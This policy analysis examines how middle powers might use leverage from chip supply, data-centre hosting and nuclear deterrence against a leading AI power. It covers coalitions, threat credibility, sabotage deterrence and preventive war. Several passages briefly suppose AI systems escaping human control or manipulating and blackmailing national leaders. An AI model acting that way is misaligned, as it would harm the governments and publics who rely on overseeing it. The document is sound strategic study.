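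Suppose the leader is four months ahead when AI suddenly makes its research five times faster. Over the next four months, the leader makes as much progress as it used to make in 20. The follower, still working at the old speed, reaches the point where the leader's research accelerated. If the follower's research then accelerates as well, the gap stops growing, but it has gone from four months of progress at the old rate to 20.

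The lag, measured in months, stays at four throughout this time. If the follower cannot speed up, perhaps because it lacks chips, the gap keeps growing.

| Speed of the leader's research | Old-rate progress in a 4-month lag | Old-rate progress in a 7-month lag | Gap after a year if only the leader speeds up, starting 7 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4 months | 7 months | 7 months |
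| 2 times faster | 8 months | 14 months | 19 months |
| 5 times faster | 20 months | 35 months | 55 months |
| 10 times faster | 40 months | 70 months | 115 months |

On Epoch's index, a fivefold speed-up would widen the 8-point gap to 40 points, assuming the index still works at that level. GPT-5.5 scores only 32 points higher than the original GPT-4 from March 2023. If the length of task that models can handle doubled every four months before the speed-up, the leader's models could handle tasks 32 times as long as the follower's, instead of twice as long.

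Governments that want to know whether a lead is becoming decisive should watch the gap in ability as well as the lag in months. If the leader's progress speeds up, the gap in ability grows even when the lag stays the same.

### Is research already speeding up?

Anthropic estimates that its models lead 26% of its research, but this could speed the research up only modestly. If the models did their 26% instantly and people did the rest at the old pace, one step after another, research would be only 1.35 times faster (1 divided by 0.74). For research to be five times faster, AI would have to do 80% of the work. This calculation could understate the speedup, because AI can also run experiments that nobody would have had time for.

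The argument for a large speed-up rests on the rapid growth of AI labour. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that total human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the cognitive work that AI systems can do grows more than 500 times faster. This growth makes little difference while AI contributes only a small share of total research effort. Once AI contributes as much as people do, the total would begin to grow at roughly the rate of AI labour. The paper still expects uneven progress, with mathematics and computer science advancing fastest and fields that need slow or expensive experiments lagging behind.

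CFR suggests that the American lead may already be widening because American companies use AI to develop their next models. The published lags don't settle whether this is happening. Epoch's general figure rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, while AISI's cyber figure fell. As the example shows, an acceleration can fail to show up at all in a lag measured in months. Nearly all these comparisons also use models that the public can buy or download, and a company's best internal model may be well ahead of those.

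Forecasts of when more capable AI will arrive differ by years. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection, Miles Brundage predicts that by 2027 AI will be capable of most economically valuable tasks that people do on a computer. Forecasters on the website Metaculus expect the first general AI system later, though their definition also requires it to pass robotics tests. In February 2025 they expected it in mid-2030, and by July 2026 they expected it in October 2032.

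### How long replacement would take

Memory may be the easiest of the main chip supplies to replace. SK Hynix plans to start production at a plant in the United States in 2029, about five years after announcing it. The plant will stack and package memory chips that will, at first, still be made in South Korea. But the American company Micron also makes high-bandwidth memory and could expand production in the United States.

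A factory for advanced processors takes about as long to build. TSMC started building in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production at the end of 2024, using a process a generation behind its newest one in Taiwan. TSMC cooperated fully and sent engineers from Taiwan, and the work would have gone more slowly without that cooperation. Each American factory that TSMC or SK Hynix opens shortens the period in which Taiwan or South Korea can use chips as leverage, so their governments might ask for something lasting in return before they approve the next one.

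Lithography machines are much harder to replace. ASML shipped its first extreme ultraviolet prototypes in 2006, but chipmakers did not use the technology for mass production until 2019. A second manufacturer would need less than 13 years, because it would know that the method works and could hire people who had built the machines. ASML makes the light source in San Diego, so some of those people are already in the United States. But the mirrors come from Zeiss in Germany, and a new supplier would probably need at least several years to learn to make them.

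If Brundage's forecast is right, the United States would reach very powerful AI before it could replace any of these suppliers. If the Metaculus forecast is closer, the country could by then have replaced the suppliers of much of the memory and some of the processors, but probably not of the lithography machines.

Replacement could become faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects technology as a whole to make a century of progress in a decade. At that pace, 13 years of development would take about 16 months. Lithography would probably take longer, since engineers have to build machines, test them and rebuild them. Fearon adds in the RAND collection that a brilliant design still requires factories and thousands of small decisions by people with conflicting interests. AI might advise those people, but it could not remove their conflicts of interest.

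### Slow to replace and slow to hurt

A supplier that is hard to replace may still be unable to do much damage in time. The table continues the earlier example, in which the leader's compute would otherwise grow 2.5-fold a year. It shows how much computing the leader would lose if others acted today, out of the total it had planned to do before gaining a decisive lead. In the last column, 40% of the leader's chips are abroad and the host shuts them down for good, while new chips keep arriving at the leader's own data centres.

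| Time left before a decisive lead | Suppliers stop all new chips | Suppliers stop new chipmaking equipment | Host shuts down 40% of the leader's chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 11% | 1% | 36% |
| 6 months | 21% | 3% | 32% |
| 1 year | 39% | 11% | 24% |
| 2 years | 65% | 33% | 14% |

The leader would take longest to replace an equipment supplier, but the supplier also has to act earliest. With a year left, an equipment embargo would reduce the leader's planned computing by only about a tenth. A host's threat works at once, but it matters less in a slow transition because the leader can build elsewhere. A coalition that includes both suppliers and hosts is prepared for either a fast or a slow transition.

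Losing compute also slows progress less than these percentages suggest, because compute is only one source of progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated in early 2025 that the compute used to train leading models was growing 4.5-fold a year, and that better training algorithms and improvements made after training each had the same effect as tripling that compute every year. Together, the three were equivalent to about a 40-fold increase in compute a year.

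If an embargo froze the amount of compute used for training, the other two factors would still have the effect of increasing it ninefold each year. That is 3.2 doublings instead of 5.3, or about 60% of the usual pace.

The true figure would probably be lower, because researchers need chips to find and test better algorithms. But if AI sped up that research, software would account for more of the progress and the chip embargo would matter less. Chip suppliers therefore have the most leverage before an intelligence explosion begins. They could regain some once the leader had made the easy software improvements.

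### Why a decisive lead may never come

Some kinds of leverage may last indefinitely. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that even superintelligence is unlikely to free a country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7% as many people as the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. An enormous American advantage in soldiers, tanks and warheads has not changed that, and Fearon sees no reason why an enormous advantage in AI would.

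To escape retaliation, the leader would have to destroy all of an opponent's nuclear weapons in a first strike or stop any that survived. For the first strike, it would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stores at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to work the first time, and nobody could test the whole plan in advance. Fearon doubts that AI could even estimate the chance of success reliably. The opponent could meanwhile add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and move its weapons at random.

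He considers a perfect defence even less likely. If missiles could no longer get through, a desperate state could smuggle small bombs into the leader's cities or hide them on the seabed near its ports. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences cannot stop, apparently in part because it is concerned about American defences.

Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can win if it cares more about the outcome. China would presumably accept more risk to keep its independence than the United States would accept to take it away.

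Patell and Guest also say it is "not at all clear" that a decisive lead is possible, because the leader would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could bear. They add that rivals might find strategic advantages outside AI, but accept that a small lead could compound into a much larger one.

The case for nuclear deterrence is strong, but deterrence protects only some of what weaker parties want. Fearon says nuclear weapons help a state resist coercion over vital interests. No government could credibly threaten nuclear war over the price of access to an AI model. A nuclear-armed state that fell far behind might therefore keep its territory and its government while the leader took nearly all the economic gains.

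Most middle powers do not have nuclear weapons. Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Canada rely on American protection, which cannot shield them from American pressure. Britain has its own warheads but draws its missiles from a stock that the United States maintains. Fearon's argument gives China and Russia good reason to think they have more time, but it gives these countries very little reason to think so.

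Timing could matter even for nuclear powers. Fearon thinks a state can restore its deterrent if AI weakens it. But building new launchers or hiding weapons takes time, and he expects the arms race to be dangerous. He also concedes that a country whose AI could disable an opponent's military networks while protecting its own would gain a great advantage in conventional war, at least for a while. He has no answer to an AI that could manipulate or blackmail a country's leaders, though he regards that as far-fetched.

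### Recognising the turning point too late

A weaker party would find it hard to know when the leader was close to a decisive lead, which complicates the otherwise reasonable plan of selling chips until then and making demands at that point. In the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger comes from a long period in which states cannot tell how capable their rivals' AI is. Brundage writes that decisions by private developers already change the competitive balance within weeks or months. Governments usually take longer than that to agree on a response.

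Evidence also reaches outsiders late. Testers often see a model only when its developer is about to release it, and the developer may have been using it for months by then. Progress can also come in jumps. AISI says that two models it tested in April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest increases in cyber ability since it began testing in 2023. If a government waits for a steady trend in such results before demanding concessions, the next jump could make a developer's lead decisive first.

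The leader's beliefs can also end a weaker party's leverage early, as Britain found in 1942, almost three years before the Americans had a bomb. An AI leader that expected superintelligence within a year might dismiss a threat to its chip supply, even if that forecast proved wrong and it still needed the chips.

As with inspection findings, weaker parties should choose their warning signs in advance and act on them without waiting for certainty. Some of these signs will be false alarms, and a supplier that acts on one could lose sales and goodwill for nothing. These losses are easier to bear if the first response is small, such as asking for an inspection, and if each party watches for the sign that matters most to its own leverage. The durations below are rough estimates, and a fast intelligence explosion would shorten most of them.

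| Leverage | Likely duration | What would show it ending |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' labour | A few years at most | A developer's research continues at full speed after many staff leave |
| Customers and capital | A few years | Developers pay for new data centres from their own profits, or move most of their chips from customers to research |
| Turning to China | As long as Chinese models stay within about a year of American ones | The lag on private tests passes a year, or the gap in ability grows while the lag stays the same |
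| Memory and processors | Three to five years, but an embargo needs about a year to do serious damage | American factories can meet most of the leader's needs, or the leader has stored a year's supply |
| Critical minerals | Several years | New refineries open outside China, or chipmakers build up large stocks |
| Chipmaking equipment | Perhaps ten years, but an embargo needs about two years to do serious damage | A chipmaker starts mass production with another company's lithography machines |
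| Data centres on foreign soil | As long as they hold a large share of the leader's compute | The leader sends nearly all its new chips home, or moves its research there |
| Nuclear retaliation | Possibly indefinite | A rival can track submarines and mobile launchers continuously, or break into isolated command systems |

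## Threats, coalitions and refusals

A government that sees its leverage running out has to decide quickly whether to make a demand. It also has to decide what it will do if the leader refuses, because the leader will ignore a threat it expects the government to abandon.

### When a threat is worth carrying out

Suppose a country would lose 100 if the leader came to dominate it, and stopping chip sales would cost the country 10. After a refusal, the country gains from carrying out its threat only if:

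chance that acting prevents domination × loss from domination > cost of acting

With these numbers, the threat is credible only if the country thinks an embargo has more than a 10% chance of preventing domination. At 5%, the country would lose 10 for an expected gain of 5, and the leader can work this out too, so it would not believe the threat. At 20%, the expected gain is 20, which is more than the country would lose.

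This assumes that the leader will certainly dominate the country if nobody acts. If the country puts the chance of that at one in four, the same embargo is worth only 5 and it would not go through with the embargo. A government therefore has to believe that a decisive lead is coming and that it can still help prevent one. Ministers who think AI is an ordinary technology see little to prevent, while the most alarmed may think it is already too late.

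A credible threat can still fail if the demand is too large. If the leader would lose 30 units from an embargo and 50 from the concession, it refuses, the country making the threat carries it out, and both are worse off. The leader should accept a demand if it would lose only 20 by conceding. This favours modest demands, such as a right to inspect certain data centres.

The leader must also believe that conceding will end the threat. A supplier that wins inspection rights this year could threaten the same embargo next year to demand a copy of the model weights. The weaker party therefore also has a commitment problem. It could reduce the problem by signing a long supply contract or delivering some chips in advance, though either would weaken its leverage.

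### Why coalitions fall apart

Joint action can make an empty threat credible. Suppose five suppliers would each lose 100 under domination, an embargo costs each supplier 10, and each embargo adds 5 percentage points to the chance of preventing domination. No supplier would act alone, because its expected gain of 5 is less than its cost of 10. If all five act, the chance rises by 25 percentage points, and each is better off by an expected 25 − 10 = 15.

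But a supplier that stays out pays nothing and still benefits from the 20% chance the other four create, so it gains 20 instead of 15. Each supplier would rather leave the cost to the others, so nobody acts, although all five would be better off if they all did.

Free-riding stops being attractive if the embargo works only when everyone joins, because a member that left would lose its own gain of 15. Countries that host data centres are close to this situation, since the leader can move its work elsewhere unless all of them act. But in the chip supply chain, the Netherlands and Taiwan could each do great damage alone, so each may hope that the other takes the risk.

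Partners can also make it easier for one of them to act by replacing some of what the leader withdraws from it. Liu (2026) recommends partnerships between middle powers with complementary strengths in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, and thinks these countries can't achieve full independence in AI.

The leader can easily break a coalition that needs every member by making a private deal with one of them. It only has to offer that member slightly more than 15, even if the leader would lose hundreds from the embargo. The member should ask for the benefits up front, since a private promise to spare one ally is no easier to enforce than a public promise to spare all of them. But a government facing an election may be happy to take investment and chips now.

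The United Arab Emirates made a deal of this kind. According to Chatham House, it gave up its hopes of full technological independence and became the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American programme to build very large data centres. It used its money, energy and regional position to get advanced models and a place in the American data centre network. The deal may well have been good for the Emirates, but it deprived any future coalition of a rich member with plenty of energy.

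MIRI's *The Coalition* argues that a serious enough danger unites even bitter rivals, as the threat from Nazi Germany united the Soviet Union with the Western Allies. But that alliance formed late. In August 1939 Stalin chose a private deal with Hitler, which gave him part of Poland, over an alliance with Britain and France. He joined their side only after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941. States that wait until they all feel the danger from AI may have lost their leverage by then.

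### An agreement that waits for a fifth of the world

A follow-up to *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* proposes a treaty through which middle powers would try to stop anyone, including the superpowers, from developing superintelligence. The treaty would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20% of both the world's economic output and its population. Members would then restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them.

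If an outsider continued dangerous research, all members would increase the penalties together, from targeted sanctions to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they would claim a right of self-defence.

The threshold does solve the problem of acting alone. A country can sign without fear of paying for an embargo that has almost no chance of working, and members avoid provoking Washington or Beijing while the coalition is still weak.

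The 20% threshold does less to prevent free-riding. Once members make up 20% of the world economy, another country can stay out and still benefit from their efforts. The drafters want trade restrictions to make staying out expensive, but an outsider could still trade freely with the other 80%. Members would also have to restrict their use of American AI services, which most allies are trying hard to keep. Joining might therefore cost more than staying out at first. If enough countries joined, staying out would become the more expensive choice, and the drafters hope the superpowers would eventually join to avoid being the last ones outside.

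Output and population are also poor measures of leverage over AI. The European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia produce roughly 30% of the world's output but have only about 9% of its people, so the treaty would not take effect until India or several other populous countries joined them. But India, Britain, France, Italy, Canada, Brazil, Spain, Australia, Mexico and Indonesia could meet both conditions, even though none of them is a major producer of advanced lithography machines, processors or high-bandwidth memory.

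Such a group would also have little computing power. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power*, in May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters and China had 15%, leaving about 10% for everyone else.

A better trigger might be the signatures of the few countries whose supplies the leader cannot replace. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan could agree that none of them has to act until all four have signed. But any one of them could then block the agreement, and Washington would know which governments to pressure.

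The 20% rule has a milder version of the same weakness, since the leader can watch the membership grow and concentrate on the countries that would push the total over the threshold. When a critic pointed out that the United States could pressure members one at a time, one of the drafters suggested very heavy penalties for deserters. In the five-supplier example, a penalty just above 5 would stop free-riding. If the leader also offered a deserter 12, the penalty would have to exceed 17. But a country that feared the penalty might never join.

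The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues avoids much of this by starting with the United States and China. That coalition would have enormous leverage from the first day, but middle powers would still have to find a way to bring the two together. The 20% treaty also depends on timing, as its drafters admit, because even complete economic isolation may not stop a superpower once it believes superintelligence is within reach.

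### How the leader can make a threat empty

Instead of conceding to a credible threat, the leader can change the calculation so that the weaker party no longer wants to act. The table starts from the earlier case, in which acting means losing 10 for a 20% chance of preventing a loss of 100.

| Leader's reply | Expected gain from acting | Cost of acting | Does the weaker party act? |
|---|---|---|---|
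| Does nothing | 20 | 10 | Yes |
| Threatens retaliation that would cost the weaker party 15 | 20 | 25 | No |
| Offers a private deal worth 12 | 20 | 22 | No |
| Hides its progress, so the weaker party sees only a one in three chance of domination | 7 | 10 | No |
| Speeds up, so acting has only an 8% chance of success | 8 | 10 | No |

Retaliation is the easiest of these for Washington, as the order of June 2026 showed. But it also harms the leader, and a leader that needs chips may prefer a small concession to a long dispute with its suppliers.

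An AI leader could only partly hide its progress. Outsiders can spot a large data centre, but *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* notes that they would struggle to tell which algorithms it is running. Katzke and Futerman (2024) write in *The Manhattan Trap* that a project to build superintelligence would probably be too large to keep secret. Rivals would then know that the project existed but would have to guess how far it had got. Some would underestimate it and do nothing, while others would assume the worst.

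Speeding up gives the weaker parties less time, but it also gives the leader less time to make its systems safe. A rival may respond by speeding up too.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models this choice for two countries. Each can develop AGI at a normal pace or accelerate by neglecting safety, and exactly one will develop it first. If the advantage of being first is greater than the perceived risk of accelerating, both are likely to accelerate. If the risk is greater, they may still accelerate, but an agreement not to is more stable.

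For example, suppose coming first is worth 100 more than coming second, and accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 80%. Accelerating then brings an expected gain of 30, so each country will accelerate if it thinks the expected harm from the added risk is less than 30. If both accelerate, each again has a 50% chance of coming first, but both now face the added risk.

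### Why a leader might concede, or refuse

In the two-country example, if a structural concession reduced the difference between first and second place from 100 to 40, the gain from accelerating would fall from 30 to 12. A leader worried that a rival will cut corners therefore has a selfish reason to make losing less terrible. It may also want to keep its chip supply, its military bases in allied countries and its allies' help against the other great power.

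People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that other governments know this. Katzke and Futerman argue that these assumptions give a further reason for restraint. If they are true, a race invites an attack by rivals who fear for their survival. It also increases the danger of losing control of a system powerful enough to defeat any army. Even if the system obeyed, whoever controlled it would have so much power at home that a democracy probably couldn't survive.

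They conclude that states face a trust dilemma. Each would prefer that nobody race, and will race only if it expects the others to. Inspections could then be enough to make restraint rational. In Abraham and colleagues' model, by contrast, a country may want to accelerate even when it trusts its rival not to. A leader that thinks the risks are small and the prize is huge will probably behave this way, and information alone will not change its mind.

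Such a leader may also refuse because it expects to need its suppliers for only another year, fears that the first concession will lead many other countries to ask for the same thing, or doubts that a small concession would reassure anyone. Patell and Guest warn that the United States might not learn whether its assurances had convinced an adversary until it was too late. They recommend regular diplomacy partly to find out.

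Some Americans would also object in principle to rewarding adversaries. Patell and Guest reply that reassurance is meant to protect the United States. A war with China would be extremely damaging even if America was likely to win, so giving up the ability to destroy China as an independent state could be a good bargain. At points in the Cold War, the United States designed its nuclear forces to keep relations with the Soviet Union stable, even though this made it somewhat less able to win a nuclear war.

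This answer is good when the leader offers restraint on its own initiative, but weaker when the leader gives in to a threat, because other governments may learn that threats work. The leader can limit the damage by getting something in return, such as a guaranteed supply of chips, so that the concession looks like an ordinary trade.

### Preventive war and deterrence by sabotage

A great power that is losing the race could attack before the leader's advantage becomes decisive, which would be more dangerous than an embargo.

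Katzke and Futerman identify three situations in which a race would not carry a significant risk of such a war. Adversaries might not understand what superintelligence means, the project might stay secret, or adversaries might think they could still win. None of these is reassuring for the leader, because the first contradicts the usual case for racing, the second is unlikely, and the third means the leader could lose.

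*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes turning this danger into a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that tried to dominate others through superintelligence should expect rivals to sabotage its project before it succeeded. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on a threat to retaliate after an attack, this form relies on a threat to act first.

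Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that rivals would be tempted to interfere anyway. They want states to make that interference more predictable by explaining which activities alarm them, responding mildly at first, and agreeing on ways to check each other's projects. They most want to deter AI research carried out entirely by AI systems.

Critics at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, point out that a state loses about as much by stopping a project as by having it sabotaged. Suppose the project is worth 100 and sabotage would succeed 70% of the time. Continuing is then worth 30 on average and stopping is worth nothing, so the state continues. The threat of sabotage deters it only if successful sabotage would cause further losses of more than about 43.

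Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even against a determined racer, because the racer would have to spend heavily on protection and might choose less alarming methods. This is a reasonable argument that the threat would cause delay, but delay is much weaker than deterrence. It could still matter a lot to a chip supplier, whose embargo needs time to work.

They also disagree with David Abecassis about the time available. He argues that fully automated research might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for anyone to respond. They say most projections range from months to years.

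Middle powers could not credibly make such threats against the United States, but they might benefit if China did. A leader that feared sabotage would have more reason to accept inspections, which a middle power could help run. But an attack based on bad intelligence could start a war that drew in every American ally. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that danger but attribute it to the race itself.

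In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine three scenarios and judge preventive war unlikely. They think a state is more likely to attack to keep its monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. A weaker party that carried out a threat to enter the race could therefore be attacked as it tried to catch up with the leader.

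Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* also considers preventive conflict unlikely, as long as policymakers understand how hard it is to win a major war decisively. Modern armed forces adapt to each other, and even a perfect intelligence would win few easy victories.

Much depends on whether governments believe superintelligence would be decisive. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* puts the chance that the only country with superintelligence would gain a decisive lead above 50%. One reader who had studied the question put it below 10%. Another expected superintelligence to look to other countries mostly like a harmless commercial product, with military uses that spread gradually. In that case, there might never be a moment when any government felt it had to attack, but few would feel they had to demand concessions at any particular moment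 either.

Mistaken beliefs can also make war more likely. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count aircraft or missiles, so both sides might enter a war expecting to win. Even a groundless fear of a first strike could make a state quick to fire in a crisis. A state that was falling behind might also be tempted to automate decisions about its nuclear weapons, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent.

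Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, and urge the United States not to provoke it into doing so. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States prepare to withstand shocks whatever course AI takes, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. Middle powers could prepare in the same way to limit the harm they would suffer if a demand failed.

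### The costs to everyone else

A government will make a credible threat only if it thinks domination is a real possibility, so anyone who wants weaker parties to bargain has to convince them of this. The same belief could frighten their rivals into racing or fighting. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, describes the resulting dilemma over whether to tell policymakers everything about how powerful AI might become, or say little and hope that powerful AI brings stability when it arrives. Keeping governments ignorant is unlikely to work now that AI companies discuss superintelligence in public. Advocates can still argue for inspections without telling every government that the winner will dominate the world.

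Success would bring its own risks. Forethought warns that several strong powers might go to war, compete recklessly, hand too much control to misaligned AI, and find it harder to prevent harm from biological weapons.

Its main counterargument is that nobody outside a single dominant power could correct that power's failures, for example if the United States controlled the world and the American political system then failed. Stronger middle powers would mean more democracies and more than one way of governing a society with advanced AI. They would also want the United States to stay democratic, because they would expect a democratic America to be a more reliable ally.

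Having more powers raises the risk of a ruinous AI accident but lowers the risk of worldwide tyranny. Suppose each power's AI project has a 2% chance of an accident that ruins everyone. With one project the risk is 2%, but with five it is almost 10%. Now suppose each power has a 20% chance of becoming a lasting tyranny. If one power dominates, the whole world faces that 20% risk, but the chance that five independent powers all become tyrannies is about 0.03%. Real powers would not be fully independent, because rivals copy each other's shortcuts and a tyranny may conquer its neighbours.

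The concessions a weaker party asks for affect people far beyond the two sides. If an ally builds its own frontier model, that creates another project that could go wrong. Forethought advises middle powers against trying, mainly because they would struggle to catch up. With the power to inspect the leader's project or switch off part of its compute, an ally could act as an independent check without starting another project.
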